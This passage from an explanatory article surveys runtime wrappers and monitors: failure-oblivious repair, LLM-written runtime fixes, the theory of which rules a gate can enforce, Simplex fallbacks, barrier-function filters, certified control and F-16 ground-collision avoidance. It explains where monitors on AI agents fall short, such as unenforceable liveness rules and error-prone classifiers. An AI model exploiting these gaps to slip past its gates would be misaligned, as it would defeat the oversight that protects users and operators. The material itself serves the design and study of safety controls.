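He also describes how to combine several of these methods to make a program "immortal", at least as far as its software goes. The program ignores memory errors, exits infinite loops and reuses a fixed amount of memory so it can't run out. It never stops, but the quality of its results depends on the program and what people use it for.

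### Following the invented values

The program may use an invented value in a calculation, store the result and send that to another program. Recovery shepherding tracks how the value spreads. *Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding*, by Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard, describes a tool called RCV that handles two common errors, dividing by zero and using a null pointer (a memory address that doesn't refer to any object).

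RCV does nothing until one of these errors occurs. Then it supplies zero as the result of the division or the read, discards a write through the null pointer, or skips a call to a function that isn't there. It tags the invented value and every value the program computes from it. A tag disappears when the program overwrites the value or frees the memory that holds it. When no tags are left, RCV detaches.

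While tags remain, RCV can stop information from leaving the program. By default, it blocks file writes and messages to other programs but lets the program keep updating the screen.

The researchers chose their test cases more systematically than in 2004. They took every error of these two kinds in a public database of security flaws from January 2011 to March 2013, provided that a triggering input was publicly available and that they could reproduce the failure. This gave them 18 errors in seven applications, including the Chromium web browser and LibreOffice. They then compared each repaired run with a version in which developers had fixed the fault:

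- On the triggering inputs, 17 of the 18 programs survived. The remaining one hit an assertion and stopped.
- Twelve gave the same output as the fixed version. Another five matched it except in what they printed about the error.
- In 13 cases, RCV confirmed that every tagged value had gone, always in under a minute.

Long and colleagues also read the source code to work out what would happen on other inputs, and their findings were less favorable. For 11 errors, RCV would always match the developers' fix, apart from error messages. For three more, the results would differ but be acceptable. For another three, they would simply differ. The source code for the last error was unavailable.

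RCV did well partly because a zero often makes a program do nothing, which was often the right response. Many of the errors came from a malformed piece of input that the programmer had forgotten to check for, and the proper fix was to skip it. In Chromium, for example, a web page with a broken video link crashed the whole browser. With RCV, the page appeared with a black box in place of the video, exactly as it did after the developers' fix.

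Tracking makes a program about 80 times slower until RCV detaches. Tracking also covers only the values that the program computes from an invented one, not decisions based on it. For example, if an invented balance of zero makes a program mark an account as "closed", the word "closed" carries no tag, so it can remain after RCV has detached and reach a file later.

RCV logs a blocked file write but does not tell the program that the write failed, so a user who saves a document during recovery may wrongly believe it was saved. The researchers suggest holding such writes until the user can inspect and approve them.

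### Should the program have stopped?

The opposite policy, known as fail-fast or fail-stop, is to halt at the first sign of an error. Halting makes the failure obvious, whereas a program that keeps running may give a wrong answer that looks right, and other people or programs may act on it.

One of RCV's tests involved a function that turns text into a date in PHP, a language for building websites. A proposed fix made the function return "false", which signals an error, when it ran out of memory. With RCV it returned zero, which PHP treats as midnight on 1 January 1970. A person might notice the odd date on a screen, but a program calculating interest from it would probably use it anyway. Tagging could not help, because the error appeared only when there was too little memory to run the tracking software.

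Another objection is that letting a faulty program run on hides its faults from the people who could fix them. Rinard and colleagues accept this and warn that developers may become careless if they expect a tool to handle their errors. They suggest banning failure-oblivious computing during development.

Rinard usually answers that stopping a faulty program suits developers better than users. *Patching Program Errors*, a commentary in the *Communications of the ACM*, adds that developers feel responsible for what their programs do. Automatic repair bypasses the reasoning behind the program, and it is unclear who is responsible for the result. This concern is valid, especially where a wrong result could injure someone.

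But stopping can injure people too. The commentary cites the Ariane 5 rocket, whose control software hit an arithmetic error shortly after launch and shut down. The backup did the same, leaving the rocket with no control. Long and colleagues point out that the software never used the value it was calculating, so inventing one and continuing would have saved the mission. This is a strong argument against halting a flight controller, but a weaker one for inventing values, because the software might use the next bad number to steer the rocket.

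Whether a faulty program should keep running or stop depends mostly on how far an error can spread and whether anyone can see it. The tests fit the distinction Rinard had already drawn between resilient responses and safe exits. Continuing to run worked for servers that handle separate requests and for a video player whose user can judge the picture. Stopping makes more sense for accounting programs, where one wrong figure corrupts others and nobody can tell by looking. A controller for a moving vehicle needs some way to keep operating, preferably one that engineers have already tested.

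Tagging moves some systems from the second group towards the first, because it can hold back doubtful results while the rest of the work continues. It can't rescue a program whose main result depends on the invented value. None of these tools reacts to an error that gives no signal, such as a wrong formula that produces an ordinary-looking number.

### Asking a language model for the repair

Discarding a write or returning zero ignores what the program is for. Since 2024, researchers have tried using a language model to write repairs that fit the situation. PromptLayer's *LLM as Runtime Error Handler* describes a system called Healer, which steps in when a program hits an error that its own code does not handle. Healer gives the model the error message and the program's current state. The model writes a short piece of code to fix the problem, Healer runs it, and the program continues.

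GPT-4, with no special training, enabled programs to recover from 72.8 per cent of errors. GPT-3.5 did about as well after extra training on the task. Each repair took less than four seconds, which is fine for a program that processes files overnight but far too slow for flight control. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably recover more often.

A similar system, RoboRepair, repairs robot programs. In an example from PromptLayer's *Self-Repairing Robots*, a robot looking for a backpack has searched two rooms when it finds the third one locked. RoboRepair gives a language model a record of the steps already taken, and the model writes a new program that doesn't search the first two rooms again. Avoiding repeated steps matters more for a robot than for most software, since repeating a physical action can waste time or do damage.

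A model can choose a more sensible value than zero, but this makes a wrong choice harder to spot. A date set to zero often appears as 1 January 1970, which looks suspicious, whereas a model might supply a wrong but plausible date, such as last Tuesday's. Developers can also study a fixed rule before they install it, while a language model writes its repair as the program runs and could include a command that deletes a file. Anyone who uses such a system therefore has to treat the model as another unreliable component and restrict what its code can do.

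## Which rules a wrapper can enforce

No wrapper can enforce every rule, even with a monitor that never makes a mistake, mainly because some rules depend on what the component does later and a monitor can observe only what it has done so far. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a wrapper can enforce. The answer depends on whether the wrapper can only stop the component, can delay its actions, or must decide on each action immediately.

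### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions a component takes. In the payment example, "pay the stationer $400, pay the stationer $400" is a short trace. A trace can also be infinite, because a server may run with no planned end. A rule divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace that has broken the rule in a way no continuation can fix. Under the cap of $1,000 per recipient, payments of $400, $400 and $300 to one supplier form a bad prefix, because they total $1,100 and no later payment can reduce that total.

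A rule is a safety property if every violation of it contains a bad prefix. The cap is an example. The term has little to do with danger, so a rule against paying anyone on a Tuesday is also a safety property.

A liveness property is a rule that any finite trace can still go on to satisfy. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property because, however many unconfirmed payments the assistant has made, the next action could be a confirmation. Many everyday rules combine liveness and safety, such as "pay every genuine invoice, but never more than $1,000 to one recipient".

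In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker apply soundness and transparency to whole traces. Soundness requires every trace that comes out of the monitor to obey the rule, and transparency requires a trace that already obeys the rule to keep its meaning. A gate that refuses every payment is sound, but it isn't transparent because it also refuses to pay a genuine $400 invoice. Allowing every payment would make the gate transparent but let through payments that break the rule.

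Transparency is a limited guarantee because it covers only traces that obey the rule from beginning to end. Once the assistant has proposed a payment over the cap, a gate could refuse every later action, including small payments to other suppliers, and still count as transparent. The payment gate is far more useful because it refuses only the payment over the cap and then carries on, but the definition of transparency doesn't require this.

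### Monitors that watch and stop

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break the rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own.
- The monitor can't foresee what the program will do. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop the program now, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program might halt before it gets there.
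- The monitor has to reject a bad run at some definite point, after a finite number of steps.

It follows that every violation has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. Once the payment has gone through, a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except serve that customer. But it can't guarantee the service, because the provider can simply do nothing.

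He expresses enforceable rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states. Each state allows certain steps, and each step leads to a particular state. For example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first state allows everything, and reading a file leads to the second, which allows everything except sending. If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor stops it. For the payment cap, the state is the table of running totals.

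Several automata can run together and enforce all their rules, so a designer can write many small rules instead of one large one. But each rule covers only the actions the designer has thought to include. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the automaton has to recognise them all.

### Nobody can stop the clock

There are still some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, which ends when the time runs out. But the monitor can't prevent a violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

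Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In their setting, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes down to an action it can prevent. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed, so it can enforce this rule.
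- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time, provided the system doesn't stop in the meantime. The monitor can't prevent time from passing, and it can't stop the system in response to a tick of the clock. If the delivery doesn't come, it can only observe the deadline passing.

By the same reasoning, the invoice firm can't use a gate to ensure that suppliers confirm payments within 24 hours, but it can have the gate refuse further payments to any supplier who hasn't done so.

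### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay what the component does. Ligatti and colleagues call such monitors edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or suppress an action now and insert it later.

Their example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment back until the customer takes the apples, then releases both actions together. If the customer takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction. To anyone outside, either the whole exchange happens or none of it does. Databases use the same method when they hold back a group of changes until the group is complete.

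If every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished trace. It holds back the program's actions until the trace so far is acceptable, then releases them. For runs that may never end, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that the method works for what they call renewal properties. An endless trace obeys such a rule if and only if it keeps reaching points where the trace so far is acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program must eventually carry out an audit.

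The confirmation rule is a renewal property if one confirmation can cover all the payments before it, but not if each payment needs its own. Suppose the assistant always makes a new payment before it confirms the previous one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but there is never a moment when all of them are, so the automaton would hold everything back forever. If the firm doesn't need the actions to come out in their original order, the automaton could instead release each payment together with its confirmation.

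Delay also requires the component to carry on as if the action had already happened, but many programs need a result from each action before they can continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. They show that an edit automaton can again enforce only safety properties if it has to pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next and the component may attempt any sequence of actions.

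A monitor can regain some of the lost power by supplying the results. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, found that monitors that return a result for every action can enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An AI agent's gate usually can't put off deciding on an action until later actions are known. It can't retrieve a payment that has gone out, and the agent may need to know whether the payment succeeded before it does anything else. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied a gate that bases each decision on the proposed action and a record of the actions that have already taken effect. He proved that such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable. The theorem excludes only rules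 that no trace could satisfy.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether adding it to the history would create a bad prefix. If so, the gate blocks the action, and otherwise it allows it. The payment cap works this way.

The other half of the argument shows why a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, some endless trace breaks it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still be continued in a way that obeys the rule. If the component proposes this trace one action at a time, the gate has to allow each action, because some acceptable trace begins the same way and a transparent gate can't interfere with acceptable traces. The gate therefore allows the entire trace, which breaks the rule.

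The confirmation rule shows the problem in a single step. Suppose the confirmation is an entry that the assistant makes in the firm's accounts. The table compares two possible gates with a monitor that holds payments back:

| What the assistant proposes | Gate that allows the payment | Gate that refuses the payment | Monitor that holds the payment back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment, then a confirmation | Both happen | An acceptable payment is lost | Both happen, once the confirmation arrives |
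| A payment, but never a confirmation | The payment breaks the rule | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

When the payment comes up, the gate has the same information in both rows, so it has to make the same decision. Allowing the payment is wrong in the second row, and refusing it is wrong in the first. A better monitor wouldn't help, because the fact that distinguishes the two cases doesn't exist yet. The monitor in the last column gets both right by delaying the decision.

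But suppose the confirmation is a receipt that the supplier sends only after the money arrives. Then holding back the payment prevents the confirmation from coming, and the last column fails as well.

Ray also shows that a gate can't enforce any more rules here by substituting one action for another or by making some decisions at random. A substitute may still be less disruptive than a refusal.

The firm's best option is often to replace the rule with a similar safety property. If approval can come before payment, the firm can use "no payment without prior approval." Even if approval can't come first, it can use "no new payment to a supplier until the last one is confirmed," though it may still lose one payment to each supplier.

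Another option is to rely on something other than the gate, since these limits apply to components that might propose any sequence of actions. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system where programs must close their files before exiting, and a tool has already added the closing commands at every exit. A monitor that can only stop programs can then let them open files, even though "close every file you open" isn't a safety property. Similarly, the gate can safely allow a payment if the firm's payment software always records a confirmation afterward, but the guarantee then depends on that software.

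### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A simple mistake, such as a condition that can never be true, can produce a rule that never forbids anything. It would be useful to have a tool that reads a set of rules and reports whether any sequence of actions would break them. Ray proved that no tool can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero.

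A firm might use such a counter to track its open invoices, adding one when an invoice arrives and subtracting one when the firm pays one, with a special rule for when none are left. A second counter could do the same for refunds.

Two of these counters and a list of instructions can imitate any computer program. One counter can hold an enormous number that encodes the program's whole memory, and the other provides space for working on it. Someone could therefore write a rule set that imitates any given program, one step per action, and forbids something only if the program finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the rules ever fire could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

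A gate can still enforce these rules, since it only has to update two counters and check the current action. But nobody can build a tool that determines in advance, for every such rule set, whether there is anything to enforce.

Fortunately, many useful rules need only counters that never go down. Ray describes a class of rules for which a tool can always find the answer:

| Rule | What the gate has to remember |
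|---|---|
| Log in before using the files | Whether someone has logged in, and who |
| No recipient may get more than $1,000 | A running total for each recipient |
| No recipient may get more than $500 a day | A running total for each recipient and day |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access |

The gate enforces the daily limit by starting a new total each day and leaving the old one unchanged, rather than resetting a counter at midnight. This requires a reliable clock to supply the date.

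These rules are manageable for two reasons. First, when a total can only grow, its exact value stops mattering once it passes the limit. If payments are in whole dollars and the cap is $1,000, the tool has to consider only the totals from 0 to 1,000 and one more case, "over the cap". Second, the recipients don't affect one another. If a sequence of payments could take one recipient over the cap, a sequence of payments to that recipient alone could too, so the tool needs to examine only one recipient.

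The memory this analysis needs grows moderately with the length of the rules, but the analysis can still take a very long time. The rules may compare a counter only with a fixed number. If they could compare two counters, a designer could count invoices received and invoices paid separately, and the difference would act as a counter that can go down.

Basin and colleagues show that a computer can always determine whether a monitor can enforce a given rule, provided that a machine with a fixed number of states can check the rule. No general method exists for making this determination for a richer class of rules, which includes rules about matching nested pairs such as brackets.

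### Rules that depend on judgement

The rule "Never e-mail personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list" has the form of a safety property, since the offending e-mail completes a bad prefix. Ray's theorem covers it only if the gate can reliably detect whether a message contains personal data. In practice, the gate relies on a classifier or language model that is sometimes wrong, so it can't fully guarantee the rule, and how often it fails depends on the error rates.

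A general ban on revealing private information is harder still to enforce. Suppose the assistant pays suppliers on Monday when the firm has plenty of money and on Friday when it is short. A supplier who knows this can learn about the firm's finances from the date of a payment. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the assistant did with what it would have done with a different bank balance. Schneider uses a ban on this kind of information flow as his example of a rule that no monitor can enforce exactly, because whether one run breaks the rule depends on other possible runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as his ban on sending messages after reading a file, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing private.

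Often nobody has tried to state the rule precisely. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents. In 61 per cent of them, the agent received no security or safety rules. Another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what that meant. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead for privacy reasons in one task but answer an almost identical question in another, so no single rule could satisfy both.

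Most rules that were clear enough to check were enforceable. Hong and colleagues examined the rules for customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74 per cent). All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as checking, before the agent cancels a flight, whether the passenger has already taken it.

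A language model wrote the medical rules for the study, and these were the hardest to enforce. Without them, the share rises to 86 per cent. But the other two sets came from the few benchmarks that state checkable rules, and every such benchmark whose rules cover more than one task was for agents with a narrow job. The result is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that can do anything on a user's computer.

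The remaining rules concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Some become enforceable if the designer changes them. For example, a rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires interpreting the user's words. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

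Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for deciding which rules belong in a wrapper. The designer starts with the broad aims in an organisation's policies or in published standards for managing AI, and restates each aim as a specific control. The control states who is acting, what they want to do, what it affects, under what condition, and what the decision should be. It must also state what record it will leave and the person responsible for it.

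The designer then considers six questions:

- Does the harm have to be prevented before the action, or can people assess it only afterwards?
- Can a machine observe everything the decision depends on in time?
- Can someone write the rule precisely?
- Does applying it take little social or ethical judgement?
- Would a mistake be hard to undo?
- Will the records show clearly what happened and who was responsible?

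A rule with mostly "before" and "yes" answers is a good candidate for a check at run time. The others belong in the system's design, in later audits or with a person, and Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. He works through an invented purchasing agent:

| Requirement | Suitable for a run-time check? | Where Koch puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers may receive orders | Yes | A restricted supplier directory, and a check before each order |
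| A person must approve purchases above €5,000 | Yes | A gate that waits for approval |
| The agent may use only the systems it needs | Mostly | Limited access from the start, and checks on particular tools |
| The ranking of suppliers should be fair, explainable and open to challenge | No | The design of the ranking, regular audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something must be traceable and repeatable | Mostly | Logging during the run, and review afterwards |

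The first two requirements are similar to the payment cap, because the gate can get all the facts it needs before it decides. Fairness fails on several of the questions because assessing it takes judgement, people disagree about what it means, and a biased ranking may show up only after many orders.

Koch hasn't tested the method on a real organisation, and two designers could easily answer the six questions differently. A "yes" in the table can also guarantee less than the firm hoped. The gate for large purchases can confirm that an authorised person approved the order, but not that they read it.

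## Correcting an action or handing over to a trusted controller

A gate can safely refuse a payment because money that stays in the account does no harm. A car keeps moving even if a wrapper refuses its controller's command, so the wrapper needs something safe to do instead. It can hand control to a fallback, or it can change the command just enough to make it safe. Either way, it has to act while it can still keep the car safe.

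### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify. Simplex pairs that controller with a simpler, verified fallback. A decision module monitors the machine's state and selects which controller runs it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats Simplex as one form of run-time assurance, a general name for wrappers that check a controller's commands during operation and change unsafe ones. As with the payment cap, engineers can replace or retrain the main controller without repeating the safety proof. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for using this approach in unmanned aircraft.

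*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its complex main controller runs alongside a second one that uses the older 747's control laws and keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits. This arrangement closely matches that of the unnamed aircraft Rinard described in 2003.

The decision module switches at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time, so switching to the fallback at that point would be too late.

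The payment gate avoids this difficulty because it can always refuse the next payment. If spending is within the cap, the gate can therefore keep it there. Machines with momentum rarely have such a convenient fallback.

### When a car has to start braking

Suppose a car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle at speed v. The fallback brakes at a constant deceleration a, but the brakes take hold t seconds after the decision to switch.

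The car travels a distance of vt during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The decision module must therefore hand over before the distance to the obstacle falls to vt + v²/(2a). With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second per second (m/s²), the distances are:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Must hand over by |
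|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the decision module waits until the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect. It then brakes over the remaining 20 metres and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

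The formula assumes the speed stays constant during the delay, but the main controller may be accelerating. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 21.5 m/s before the brakes engaged and need almost 57 metres to stop instead of 50. A careful designer therefore assumes the worst command the main controller could give during the delay. The designer also has to allow for the time between checks. If the decision module checks ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks.

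No formula this simple exists for an aircraft near a mountain. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to find its recovery region. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which leaves little work for the onboard computer but becomes impractical for complicated machines. Alternatively, the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate what the fallback would do from the current state. The simulated path must avoid every hazard and end somewhere the machine can stay safely, such as a parked position for a car or a clear circle for an aircraft. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

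The designer must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If this happens as soon as the car is back inside the recovery region, the main controller may drive it to the edge again, and the car will lurch between accelerating and braking. Designers usually keep the fallback active until a separate condition holds, for example that the obstacle is gone.

### Changing the command as little as possible

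A switch discards the main controller's entire command even if a small change would make it safe. A safety filter instead chooses the safe command that is closest to the one the main controller asked for. One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, written h, and allows a command only if it satisfies this condition:

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings:

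- x is the state of the machine, here the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed.
- u is the command, here the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes.
- f(x) is the rate at which the state changes if the command is zero, and g(x) is how strongly the command affects that rate. The state as a whole changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u.
- h(x) is positive inside the region the machine must not leave, zero at its edge and negative outside.
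- ∇h(x), the gradient of h, is how much h changes with each part of the state. The first two terms of the condition therefore add up to the rate at which h itself is changing.
- α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. It sets how fast h may fall.

Far from the edge, α(h) is large, so the filter lets h fall quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so the filter stops h from falling and the machine can't cross.

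For the braking car, a suitable h is the spare distance, d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. To keep the sums short, ignore the delay and let α(h) be kh, where k is a constant. The condition becomes −v − vu/a + kh ≥ 0, which means that u can be at most a(kh/v − 1). The table shows the limit for a car at 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration the filter allows | What a switch would do |
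|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | Nothing |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Apply full brakes |

If the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 metres away, the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes the command on unchanged.

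The filter intervenes earlier than the switch but more gently, which is easier on passengers and machinery. A larger k makes it intervene later and brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle whose main controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The switch went from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter reduced acceleration gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the edge.

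Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Distance alone won't work for the car, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only afterwards. The condition would not include the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. At every point inside the region, some permitted command must also satisfy the condition. The spare distance meets this requirement, because full braking always keeps h from falling.

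### A fallback that nobody has verified

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers can prove safe, and for many machines they have no direct way to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans as the machine runs. Each step works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
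2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safely forever. For a car, the plan might be to carry out the command, pull over and stop.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe all the way through, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

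The machine must start with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces a stored plan only with another safe one. This is enough to prove that the machine always has a safe plan to follow, however badly both controllers behave.

This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, on transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components will rarely meet all three conditions, so some needless interventions are likely.

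In a simulated test of the method, neural networks (programs that learn their behaviour from data) flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided without the wrapper, but with it all 15 got across and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The method relies on the simulation, rather than the fallback, to establish safety, so the simulation has to be accurate and fast. If the simulation is too slow, the machine remains safe but keeps abandoning its task to follow old plans.

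### Making the controller show its evidence

In a self-driving car, the most error-prone step is often identifying what is on the road, not deciding how to steer. A Simplex decision module can choose correctly only if another program has interpreted the sensor data correctly, and that program usually relies on neural networks that nobody can verify.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor for such a car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. An ordinary monitor can't do all three. Suppose the monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, in falling snow. If it brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the pulses bounce back from something close, it will miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer. With a lower threshold, it might brake for snowflakes. Adding software that can tell snowflakes from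 a motorcycle makes the monitor much harder to verify.

Certified Control leaves the difficult interpretation to the main controller but makes it submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, and each sensor signs its readings so that the controller can't fake them. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is far easier than producing it.

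To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller selects lidar points and leaves out those it takes to be snow. The monitor then checks three things:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from top to bottom.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. If all three checks pass, no obstacle both taller and wider than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. If a controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow, its certificate will have a hole in it, and the monitor will reject the certificate.

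The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was confetti but no obstacle nearby, and rejected certificates from a deliberately faulty controller that left out the cables. The monitor took 32 lines of code, which the researchers verified by hand, while the code that produced the certificates took 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, although the researchers would have to trust the same libraries if the monitor itself filtered snow this way.

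The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin object. It also stops the car on a clear road if a fault in the controller makes the certificate invalid, which could be dangerous in fast traffic.

### The record in F-16 fighters

The most substantial evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a wrapper around a human pilot. It is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

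Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with the pilot as the main controller. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The computer continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the computer carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

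Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

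The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out what pilots would tolerate, a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery that would clear the ground. Pilots can also override a recovery, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

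The US Air Force began using the system in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said in December 2026 that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total but refers to June 2019 as a future date, so the count may be years out of date.

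Some of these pilots might have recovered without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an F-16 that lacked it. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before calls from another pilot woke him, and he landed safely. It seems unlikely, though, that all 13 would have recovered without the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. This figure describes the system's claimed capability, not its success rate in service. A count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and its needless pull-ups, so nobody can calculate a miss rate or a false-block rate from it.

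Militaries trust the system enough to install it on more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will add it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. While it learns, it may try something dangerous. Developers can penalize dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the right penalty is hard to choose and guarantees nothing once the program is in use. A shield instead removes unsafe actions before the program chooses, or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

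Developers build a shield from a rule and a model of the environment. Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of charge away from its charger. In the model, the robot uses one unit of charge per step, even when it stands still. The developers first mark every state that breaks the rule. Then they mark every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and they repeat this until no more states qualify. The unmarked states are those in which the robot has enough charge to reach the charger.

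If the robot has five units and is four steps from the charger, the shield allows two of its three options:

| Action | Steps to charger afterwards | Charge afterwards | Shield's decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
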